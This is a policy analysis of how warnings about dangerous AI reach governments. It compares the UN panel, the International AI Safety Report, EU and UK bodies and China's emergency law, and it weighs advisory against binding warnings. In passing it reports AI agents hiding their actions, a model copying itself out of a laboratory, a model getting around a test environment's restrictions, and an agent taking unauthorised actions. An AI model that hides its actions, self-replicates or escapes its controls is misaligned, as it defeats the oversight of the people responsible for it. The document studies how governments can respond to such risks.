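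The brief doesn't deserve credit for the meeting, because diplomats were going to discuss AI anyway. France held the Council's presidency in September and could choose the topic, and the summer's incidents gave it reason to choose AI. The speeches that journalists quoted were about AI risk in general, not the brief's findings. In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI that week, compared with five delegations four years earlier. The Center on International Cooperation also notes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, made outside the UN's processes. The brief probably did help diplomats describe the problem accurately.

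### Two reports compared

The Safety Report and the UN panel cover some of the same topics, but they have different backers and differ in how quickly they can respond.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Experts | Over 100 contributors; 29 countries and three organisations nominate advisers | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
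| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Speed | About a year between editions, with shorter updates | Annual reports, and briefs within weeks |
| Main audience | Governments at the AI summits | All UN member states |
| Duty to reply | None | None |

The Safety Report is the better reference for an official who needs to understand a danger in detail. Its team narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks and left out subjects such as bias and copyright, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. But the UN panel then chose loss of control, a central topic of the Safety Report, for its first brief. The overlap did no harm in this case, because the next Safety Report was months away and somebody needed to assess the breach quickly.

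Even a fast brief is too slow for an emergency such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. The UN panel published two months after OpenAI acknowledged the breach, long after it was over. Neither body has a procedure for warning governments within hours, and one would be hard to build because their scientists work part-time and get their evidence mainly from publications.

The two warnings are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs one body, co-chairs the other and sits on the EU's scientific panel. He is one of the most respected researchers in the field, and his presence helps keep the groups from accidentally contradicting each other. But a government that hears the same warning from all three should not count it as three separate opinions. The groups could also share his blind spots, although more than a hundred other experts have had the chance to correct them.

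### Should scientists leave out recommendations?

Both groups avoid recommendations for good reason. A scientist can establish that an agent hid its actions, but has no special authority to decide how much a country should spend to prevent this or whether safety should come before economic growth. If the panel demanded a licence for every advanced model, the United States could dismiss its whole report as an attempt at global governance. A finding about what OpenAI's agents did is harder to dismiss, especially when OpenAI has confirmed it.

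But leaving out recommendations does not make a report neutral, because its writers still choose its subjects and definitions. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the preliminary report for a definition of AI that avoids mentioning the people who build it. He argues that policies using this definition could overlook those people too. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the panel's choice of the Hugging Face breach for its first brief. These criticisms are reasons for a panel to publish how it chooses its topics and to include dissenting views, but they would apply equally to a panel that made recommendations.

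Readers also tend to infer recommendations that the panel didn't make. The panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible "options for decision-makers", but UN News reported this as a call for action under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, which Global Issues reprinted (2026). This is understandable, because describing the traditional approach to safeguards as "unravelling" suggests that someone should improve them.

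Bengio's own speech made it harder to distinguish the panel's findings from his policy views. Two days after publishing a brief without recommendations, he told the Security Council that governments should license advanced AI, require liability insurance and set up a shared system for reporting incidents (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He also called the dangers "real and imminent", whereas the panel had declined to estimate their timing. He was entitled to give his own opinions, but news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair, so a sceptical government could easily treat his proposals as the panel's and use them to question its neutrality.

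The more serious drawback is that a report without recommendations gives a government nothing definite to accept or refuse. When America's aviation safety board sends the transportation secretary a recommendation, the secretary has to answer it, and the public can see a refusal. A government can't refuse a finding such as "no single country sees enough incidents", so a minister can agree with it and do nothing. The rule against recommendations therefore works best when somebody else has the job of turning findings into proposals and governments have to decide on them by a set date.

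### The comparison with the climate panel

Climate governance has both a scientific panel and a treaty. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its reports are not binding, and it describes them as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. The IPCC published its first assessment in August 1990. That December, the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, which governments adopted in May 1992.

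Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments review their collective progress every five years, using the IPCC's reports as a main source, and each country then has to submit a new climate plan. The plan can be weak, but anyone can compare it with the evidence.

The treaty process gives scientists a hearing and a timetable, but it cannot make governments accept their findings or act on them. At the climate conference of December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a formal statement "welcoming" an IPCC report on warming of 1.5°C, which the conference had invited three years earlier. Global emissions have also risen a great deal since 1990.

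The IPCC would also be a poor model for AI in some respects. A full assessment takes several years, and government delegates approve the summary line by line, which is slow and, critics say, can weaken the wording. But once a government has approved a sentence, it can hardly deny it later. The UN's AI panel does not need government approval, so it could publish a brief in under four weeks, but no government has endorsed the findings. Given how fast AI changes, speed was probably the better choice.

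Climate scientists also have easier access to evidence. They can measure the atmosphere without oil companies' cooperation, whereas much of the evidence about an AI model is on its developer's computers. An AI treaty would therefore need rules on incident reports and access to models before its scientists could do the same job. Climate negotiators could also set targets in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI has no equally simple measure of danger.

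The AI panel is only about a year old, so it would be unfair to expect a treaty already. The IPCC had not led to one at that age either. But within months of the IPCC's first assessment, governments including the United States had agreed to start negotiating a climate treaty. In 2026, the United States rejected new global governance of AI within two days of the panel's brief. Most of the companies that an AI treaty would have to cover are based there.

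For now, the Safety Report informs a series of summits whose commitments are voluntary, and the UN panel informs the Global Dialogue, which is due to meet next in New York in 2027. The Dialogue is a discussion forum that cannot impose duties on governments or developers. The Security Council can bind states. In 2004, its resolution 1540 required every country to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The Council could in principle require similar laws for dangerous AI, but the United States has a veto. Miliband's plan for the G20 would bring the American and Chinese governments into the same discussion, but the G20 works by consensus, so either government could also block an agreement.

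## China's emergency warning system applied to AI

Unlike most of the channels described so far, China's emergency warning system requires a government that declares a warning to act on it. China built the system for dangers such as floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Since February 2025, officials have also had to monitor AI security under the national emergency plan, but no public source shows that anyone has used the system to warn about an AI model. The emergency guidance for AI services is not binding and mainly covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks.

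### How a declared warning creates duties

The legislature passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The current text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), covers four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of danger and issuing warnings, responding to emergencies, and helping the area recover. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) explains that warnings have four levels, separate from the four levels of response that apply once an event has happened.

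Under Article 64, a local government at county level or above must issue an alert when a natural disaster, an accident or a public health emergency is imminent or has become more likely. It chooses the alert level based on the urgency, how the situation is developing and the possible harm. The State Council (China's cabinet) or a department it designates sets the criteria. The local government then announces that the area has entered a "warning period" and reports to the government above it, or to a higher one if necessary.

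| Warning level | What the local government must do |
|---|---|
| Blue (level 4) and yellow (level 3) | Activate its emergency plan, collect information, have experts keep assessing the danger, publish forecasts and warn the people at risk |
| Orange (level 2) and red (level 1) | All of the above, plus at least one further measure, such as putting rescue teams on standby, evacuating people or closing places at risk |

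The law requires the government to act but leaves it a lot of choice. One of the further measures is publishing advice, so a government could technically meet its extra duty under a red alert with an announcement. Officials often do much more. In June 2024, for example, the national weather centre issued a red alert for rainstorms in seven regions, and the authorities then raised their flood response level, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades flood control emergency response level after red alert for rainstorms* (2024).

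Officials also have a personal reason to act, because they can face disciplinary action if they fail to issue an alert on time or take the required measures and damage results. The warning and its measures stay in place, with no fixed end date, until the government that issued the warning lifts it. It must do so once the facts show that the danger has passed.

The system is weak because the government that declares a warning must also carry out the duties that follow. A mayor who doesn't want to close factories can avoid the decision by not declaring a warning. Experts can advise the mayor but cannot issue an alert themselves. Article 9 does give them, like everyone else, an unusual right to complain that officials are neglecting their emergency duties. The authorities must investigate and tell the complainant the result, which comes close to a duty to answer.

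When the government proposed the revision in December 2021, it told legislators that weak rules on reporting had made information less timely and accurate, according to the National People's Congress' *关于修订《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》的说明* (2024). The revised law forbids late, false and concealed reports, and forbids anyone to obstruct a report.

### How far the system reaches AI

Chinese leaders want a warning system for AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, President Xi Jinping said that the country needed "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, as well as technical monitoring. He made a similar call in July 2026, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American AI safety institute. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin,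 urged the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. These appeals suggest that the leadership did not think the existing arrangements were enough.

The Emergency Response Law mentions AI only as a tool for responders. But the national emergency plan, in the version published in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, includes AI security in a list of subjects that officials should monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The list is weak evidence for that, since it also includes traffic conditions and plant pests.

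The plan doesn't name AI among its types of emergency. The closest types are cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, which it counts as accidents and assigns to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). An AI agent's attack on a power company would fit, but a model that could help someone design a virus might not fit any of these types until someone released it.

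The AI Safety Governance Framework is better evidence of concern about catastrophe. It comes from TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The first version, from September 2024, covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), it warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 update added preventing loss of control as a principle. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding, although it may show what later standards and regulations will contain.

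### TC260's emergency guide

TC260 has also written a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, such as chatbots. In August 2024, the CAC's head promised standards for AI emergency response, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. TC260 published a draft that December, before Xi's Politburo speech, and the final version in September 2025.

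MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and rank their severity by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most severe level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second most severe.

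The guide adapts the law's four phases to a company:

- **Preparation:** The company sets up a response team, writes plans for different kinds of incident and runs drills.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** It watches what goes into and comes out of the model, with automatic alerts for its staff.
- **Response:** It assesses the incident, contains it, if necessary by suspending the service, and tells the authorities.
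- **Review:** It investigates what went wrong and updates its plans.

Companies should report incidents in the top three severity levels immediately and those in the lowest level through routine reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. This could help a regulator respond quickly to a data leak. But AI Safety in China found no mention of loss of control in the guide, and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks. The severity scale would also work badly for a dangerous test result. If a company discovered that an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a virus, the result might not get a high rating, because no service would have failed and nobody would have lost money or been harmed.

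### Which texts are binding

Several of these documents look like parts of one system, but only some of them impose legal duties:

| Text | Status | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law (revised 2024) | Binding law | AI as a tool for responders |
| National emergency plan (2025) | Instructions to party and government bodies | Monitoring of AI security |
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Binding regulation | Registration and a security assessment before some public services launch |
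| Cybersecurity Law (revised 2025) | Binding law, but the AI clause adds no duties for developers | Better monitoring and assessment of AI risks |
| Basic security requirements (2025) | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and users' rights |
| TC260's framework and emergency guide | Guidance | Risks to prepare for and ways to handle incidents |

The foreword to another guide in the same series, TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), describes the series as technical documents that offer practical guidance on standards. A company that needs the regulator's approval still has good reason to follow this guidance. But CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says it is unclear how closely Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models.

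In May 2026 the CAC and other regulators issued joint guidelines on AI agents. AsiaOne reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. This fills part of the gap in TC260's emergency guide, although AsiaOne mentions no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

### A proposal to warn before harm occurs

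Zhang and colleagues argue that China's existing rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped. They propose requiring developers of the most advanced models to adopt frontier safety policies. These policies, like OpenAI's, would set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify what the company does when a model crosses one.

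These policies would serve the first two of the law's four phases. The thresholds and planned safeguards are a form of prevention, and regular tests are a form of early warning, like seismometers for earthquakes. The paper also suggests that developers watch for suspicious requests from users, and that companies renting out computing power look for models copying themselves. In the response phase, a developer would restrict access to a dangerous model and report it. Afterwards, it would investigate without blaming individual staff, so that they feel able to admit mistakes.

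The most practical part of the proposal is its enforcement. Chinese regulators already register many generative AI services before their public launch. Zhang and colleagues would make approval depend on the company having a frontier safety policy and on the model passing tests for catastrophic risks. This would make a voluntary commitment mandatory without waiting for a new AI law. There is some precedent in a February 2024 draft of the basic security requirements, which directed companies to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

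In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that developers can use as a template for their own policies. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risks. Crossing a red line can lead the developer to restrict further development or release. The colours are unrelated to China's legal warning levels, so crossing a red line does not trigger an official red alert.

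Few Chinese developers have gone this far. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues report that none had done so. They also cite a Concordia AI survey which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Western companies' promises are not entirely reliable either. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development, which Zhang and colleagues use as an argument for binding rules.

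The paper acknowledges that its proposal works best for dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that it relies partly on companies to audit themselves. It recommends communication channels between developers and "relevant government authorities", but it does not name the official who should receive a worrying result or set a deadline for a decision. Registration happens before a public launch, so it might not catch a model that a company uses only internally.

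### A danger that starts inside a company

Anyone can see a river rise, and the government owns many of the gauges, but the first person to notice a danger from AI may be an engineer. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou finds during a test that its model can copy itself to outside computers. Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law requires organisations to immediately report abnormal circumstances that might lead to an emergency, even if nobody has been harmed. Whoever receives the report must check it at once or pass it to the right authority.

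On paper, this duty is broader than most reporting duties in California and the EU. But the company could argue that a result in a closed test is not a sign of any emergency the law covers. The law also sets no specific fine for a company that only fails to report. If a company fails to prevent or remove a hazard and a fairly serious emergency follows, the authorities can shut the business down, revoke its licences and fine it up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000).

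If the company does report, local officials still have to decide whether to declare a warning. They would have no published criteria for a red or yellow AI alert. They would also have to choose an area to put on alert, although people could use the model anywhere, so evacuating Hangzhou would not help. The useful measures would be securing the model's weights and stopping the company from running it, but neither is on the list for the warning period. The list allows other protective measures only if another law or regulation provides for them. Once an accident has happened, Article 73 lets the government restrict equipment and suspend business activities that could spread the harm, but that may be too late if the model has already copied itself elsewhere.

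Some features of the system would suit AI well. Local officials can skip a level of government when they report. Under the national plan, they must immediately report anything that might become a major emergency, even if it does not meet the usual criteria, and escalate decisively in response to unlikely but extreme events. The CAC could also take over the case from the city if it treated the problem as a cybersecurity incident.

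A new kind of danger can still cause confusion about which rules apply. Cao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, local governments struggled to tell whether to use the emergency law or the infectious diseases law. The revised law now answers that question for epidemics but has no similar rule for AI.

### What the public record shows

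The closest real case involved OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular with Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that bad instructions or a malicious takeover could make the agent do things its users had not authorised. In March China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and important production data by mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw's use at state-owned companies and government agencies.

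These warnings led to action within weeks, apparently without any colour-coded alert. The government could act quickly because it was restricting its own agencies and companies. Its speed here is weak evidence about whether it would stop a private developer from running a valuable model.

Public sources do not show an emergency plan specifically for AI, though the industry ministry (MIIT) has one for data security, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. They also do not show who would decide on an AI warning, or whether any developer has reported a dangerous test result under the Emergency Response Law. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AISI. AsiaOne's report on the incident mentions no Chinese warning about it. The authorities may have handled such cases without a public warning.

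The rules are still changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a third version of TC260's framework in September 2026 and experts' drafts of an AI law in October. But when officials presented their 2026–2030 emergency management plans later that month, they focused on natural disasters and workplace safety. Xinhua's *China steps up efforts to build stronger emergency response system* (2026) mentions AI only as a way to develop better rescue equipment.

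## How the channels compare, and whether warnings should bind

In China, the government that declares an emergency warning also has to act on it. Most other channels separate the two jobs, and the people who receive the warning often have no duty to act.

| Who warns | On what evidence | Whom they warn | Deadline | Recipient's duty | Recipient's power to compel | Is the warning public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
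| EU scientific panel, by majority vote | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | AI Office | Two weeks to decide, longer if it asks questions | Assess | Information, evaluation, mitigation and withdrawal, backed by fines | Only if the Commission chooses |
| Britain's AISI | Its own tests, by agreement with developers | Ministers, developers and the public | None | None | None | Usually |
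| The US center | Its own tests, by agreement with developers | Commerce Department and, reportedly, the White House | None | None | None | Rarely now |
| Developers, informally | Their own research on encryption | NSA | None | None known | None made public, but strong informal influence | In part, and only later |
| Providers of models with systemic risk (AI Act, Article 55) | A serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days to report under the Code | None specified | Same as for an alert | No duty to publish |
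| Providers of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 73) | A serious incident | National regulators | Normally 15 days to report, then seven to respond | Act | Can include withdrawal or recall | No duty to publish |
| Frontier developers in California and, from 2027, New York | A critical safety incident, usually after harm | State offices | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if danger is imminent | Assess | None over the model itself | California gives legislators a yearly summary without company names |
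| International AI Safety Report | Mainly published research | Governments | None | None | Depends on the country | Yes |
| UN panel | Research and companies' disclosures | UN member states | None | None | Depends on the country | Yes |
| Chinese local governments | Signs that an emergency is imminent or more likely | The public and the government above them | No fixed number of days | Act, though the duty falls on the government that warns | Broad in an emergency, but few measures suit AI | Yes |

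Legislators have been much stricter about how fast a developer must report than about how fast an official must respond. Under Article 73, developers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 if a system may have caused a death and two if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. California gives developers 24 hours to report an imminent danger but sets no deadline for its own officials to review the report. Only two recipients in the table have a deadline to respond, and one of them, the AI Office, can extend it.

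### Freedom to warn and distance from power

The bodies that can speak most freely tend to be the furthest from anyone who can compel action. The UN panel and the Safety Report publish findings without any government's approval, but nobody is obliged to act on them. AISI publishes blunt results but advises ministers who cannot compel developers to act. The EU panel advises an office that can get a model withdrawn, but the panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert.

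The American center is an exception, because it now has neither a public voice nor a route to legal power over developers.

Some of this trade-off makes sense, because a warning that could shut a company out of the European market needs more checking than a chapter in a yearly report. That justifies care before the panel issues an alert, but it doesn't justify secrecy after the AI Office has decided what to do about it. The European Commission's regulation allows even the panel's ordinary opinions to stay unpublished if they would disclose "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to cover a trade negotiation.

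### Who has to explain a refusal

No recipient in the table has to explain to the public why it did not act on a warning. China's complaints procedure comes closest, but the authorities have to answer only the person who complained.

The EU's rules are the oddest. Article 14 of the Commission's regulation requires the AI Office to give national regulators its reasons if it refuses them help from the panel's experts, but the experts themselves might not get an explanation even if 31 of them had voted to warn about a dangerous model.

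### Do several warnings count as confirmation?

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio, worked on or reviewed the Safety Report's 2026 edition, according to its list of contributors (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Maksym Andriushchenko led a chapter, Charlotte Stix was one of the writers and Fredrik Heintz was a senior adviser. The other six were informal reviewers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the EU panel's nominated chair. Two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report.

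Many of the experts also know one another through their institutions. The European research network ELLIS (2026) counts ten of its researchers on the EU panel and has four on the UN panel. Five members of the EU panel belong or have belonged to the same research centre at the University of Cambridge.

This overlap is a smaller problem than it looks. The ten EU panel members who contributed to the Safety Report would need 21 more votes to issue an alert, and reviewing a report does not mean agreeing with it. Bengio is the only person on both the EU and UN panels, which have 99 members between them. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta on the UN panel, while the EU excludes people whose work for an AI provider could affect their independence. If two such different panels agreed about a danger, their agreement would be stronger evidence than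 agreement between two groups of like-minded academics.

Shared evidence matters more than shared members. The UN panel and the AI Office both got information about the Hugging Face breach from OpenAI, so if the company left out something important, both could make the same mistake. Suppose three panels each have a one in ten chance of raising a false alarm. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will raise one together in about one case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same faulty test, that could rise to nearly one case in ten.

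A government should therefore ask where each warning's evidence came from before it counts the warnings. AISI's test of the Astra models was real confirmation, because AISI ran its own experiment and the result supported OpenAI's rating. A repeat of the test by a second institute would be even better. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the international network of institutes agreed in February on principles for making evaluations reproducible, but had not settled what information members should share.

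A minister may learn more from one well-explained dissent than from a third panel that repeats what the first two said. The procedures that the UK government (2024) published for the Safety Report allow its writers to note dissenting views.

### The case for advisory warnings

An EU court defended keeping scientific advice non-binding in a case about animal feed. In 1998 the EU's governments banned an antibiotic from feed to protect human health, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued, and the court rejected all its claims on 11 September 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The judges reasoned that the EU's institutions could depart from the committee's advice because its members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate or political responsibility.

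The same reasoning applies to AI. Somebody has to weigh a model's dangers against the harm to hospitals and businesses that would lose access to it. Voters can remove a government that gets this wrong, but not a scientific panel.

A panel with binding powers would also become more political. Companies would lobby its members, and governments would choose members based on how they were likely to vote. The experts might then lose the reputation for neutrality that makes their warnings worth hearing.

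Experts may also hesitate to issue a warning if they know it will be binding. There is some evidence for this in the existing channels. The Commission made alerts harder to issue because of their possible consequences, even though an alert does not oblige it to act against the developer. In China, a mayor who would have to carry out the measures that follow a warning has a reason not to declare it. If the EU panel's alerts were binding, some members might wait for another test before voting for one, though neither example shows how they would vote.

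Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the current arrangement is adequate. In October she said that Europe was "well equipped" for very capable models and that regulators would use the panel's guidance (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). The EU's main argument, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), is that the AI Act already forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the EU lacks powers, but the Commission might still not use them.

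### The case for binding warnings

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has that worry. Uuk reports that Voss thinks the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast-changing technology and that its enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like. Voss is an ally of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and belongs to the same party, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition politics.

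Officials have good reasons to do nothing about an advisory warning. If the Commission withdraws a popular model, it will face angry users and probably a lawsuit from the developer, whereas if it closes an alert, probably no one could successfully sue. The official who closed the alert would face consequences only if the danger later materialised and somebody discovered the warning.

Delay also favours the developer. The imaginary company with a turnover of €20 billion has sales of about €55 million a day. If half of that depended on the suspect model, each week of delay would preserve about €190 million in sales, while the public would bear most of the risk. The company would therefore benefit from prolonging the argument about whether its model is dangerous, even if it eventually lost.

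Officials may also give way to trade or industry pressure. According to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, given the possible harmful economic and geopolitical consequences. Fears about competitiveness had already slowed the AI Act's implementation. The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group also seem concerned about such pressure. Their joint statement of 16 November, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), urges the EU to stay vigilant "in the face of external pressures".

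Virkkunen could reply that the Commission has not simply given in. She has promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition, and the AI Office has sent formal questions to two of the largest American developers. No public evidence shows that the Commission dropped a case because of trade. But a closed alert can stay secret, so outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed.

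People can call for urgent action without calling for binding warnings. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents, Nobel laureates and AI experts describe the gap in governance as "becoming a crisis". They want governments to act on the evidence, but governments could still make the decision themselves. Mehta's scheme comes closer to a binding warning, because a dangerous test result would tighten the controls on a system without an official having to agree.

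Mehta's approach partly answers the democratic objection. Elected politicians can decide in advance which results justify which restrictions, so the scientists only have to report whether a model has reached the threshold. Parliaments often make rules of this kind. For example, a driver over the alcohol limit breaks the law even if a police officer thinks he is driving well.

Supporters of advisory warnings can reply that no AI test is as conclusive as a breathalyser. AISI's Zero Energy test gave an unusually clear result, yet experts could still disagree about how much the head start and the lack of defenders mattered. If such a result automatically restricted a model, the developer would dispute the details of the test, and the testers would again be making a political decision. Automatic restrictions therefore seem best suited to a few events that are easier to establish, such as the theft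 of a model's weights, and should be temporary so that officials can correct a false alarm.

Legislators could also make it more costly for developers to ignore warnings. Brando Benifei, another member of the European Parliament, wants a new European approach to liability after the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed him about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Under a liability law, a published warning could help victims show that a developer should have foreseen the harm, which would give developers a reason to take even an advisory warning seriously. But courts would usually act only after someone had been harmed, and a secret alert would give victims little help.

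### A duty to answer with reasons

A middle option between advisory and binding warnings is to require officials to answer warnings publicly, with reasons, by a deadline. An official could still decide to do nothing but would have to defend that decision. The Pfizer judgment supports both this option and advisory warnings. The court let the institutions depart from their experts' advice but required them to explain why, with reasoning of a scientific standard at least as high as the experts' own. That requirement mainly protects companies against unjustified action, and a duty to answer warnings would give the public similar protection against unjustified inaction.

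A duty to give reasons would change the EU channel most, and it would be easy to introduce because the Commission could amend its own regulation without reopening the AI Act. The AI Office would have to give the panel its full reasons for closing an alert and publish a version without dangerous details or trade secrets. If the office admitted that it lacked staff, the EU's governments might be embarrassed into paying for more.

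In Britain, a named minister could promise to answer AISI's most serious findings, much as the government already answers select committees. This would not need a statute, but the minister would still have no power to restrict a model. The minister might report only that the government had asked the developer to delay a launch and the developer had refused. Parliament would then have a specific case to consider when it debated new powers.

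The United States could require the commerce secretary to respond on the record to the center's findings, as the transportation secretary must already respond to the country's aviation safety board. Congress would probably have to impose this rule, since an administration that receives the findings informally has little reason to adopt it voluntarily. The full response to some warnings, such as those about encryption, might have to stay secret until the weakness was fixed.

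The AI Office and the state offices could reply privately to developers' incident reports, stating whether they considered each developer's response adequate, and publish regular totals of the reports they had received and acted on. California could include its totals in its yearly summary. Answering every report publicly would be a mistake, because it could expose weaknesses before a developer had fixed them and make companies less candid.

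The international reports are the hardest to fit in, because they have no single recipient and make no recommendations. But governments already have occasions to respond. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, said at a United Nations briefing that the UN panel can update the Assembly up to twice a year in an interactive dialogue. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* states that the advisers governments nominate to it are supposed to promote its findings in their own countries. Each government could state what it had done about the main findings, or why it had done nothing. The United States might refuse, but other countries could start without it.

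China could extend its existing rule on complaints to cover reports of dangerous AI models. The responsible authority would answer the developer or scientist who made the report, and a higher authority would also see the answer. Publication seems less likely there, but a written answer would make it harder for a local official to ignore the report.

Officials could still meet such a duty with empty phrases, such as saying they take the findings "very seriously". The duty would work better if the answer had to address the main evidence and the people who gave the warning could publish a reply. Even then, some officials would give bad reasons, and some voters would accept them. But journalists, legislators and other scientists would have a specific decision to criticise, and the next official would know that they had to respond.

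## Designing a working system: owners, triggers and escalation

Even a minister with a duty to answer warnings needs them to arrive in time and with good evidence. That depends on who holds the evidence, who may warn, what triggers a warning, who owns the decision, how long the owner has to decide, who hears about it next, and what happens if the owner does nothing. Researchers have proposed answers to several of these questions, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The system proposed here, including the worked case at the end, is illustrative, and no government has adopted it.

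### Who holds the evidence

A government can get the evidence on a developer's computers by waiting for the developer to report it, demanding documents, or placing outside evaluators inside the company. Waiting takes few resources and protects trade secrets, but it lets the developer decide when the government learns of a danger. A demand can have legal force, but officials have to know what to ask for. Embedded evaluators, who ideally have the same access as employees, can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about.

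The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Governments need to know how fast models are improving because faster research leaves them less time to prepare for each new ability.

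The public has to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Liam Byrne, whose House of Commons committee had held the October hearing, wrote to the company about the redactions. On Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) refused to give the committee the missing information in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

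The evaluators' rights to publish vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic using only the company's own internal report. Anthropic's terms have improved since then. In October it gave six METR staff access to its offices and internal tools (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the terms of those agreements.

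| Evaluator | Can the company block publication? | What can the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, older terms | Yes | Any part of the review, though it removed nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, newer terms | No | Some sensitive information, but METR can disclose that it is missing and whether the findings depend on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions |
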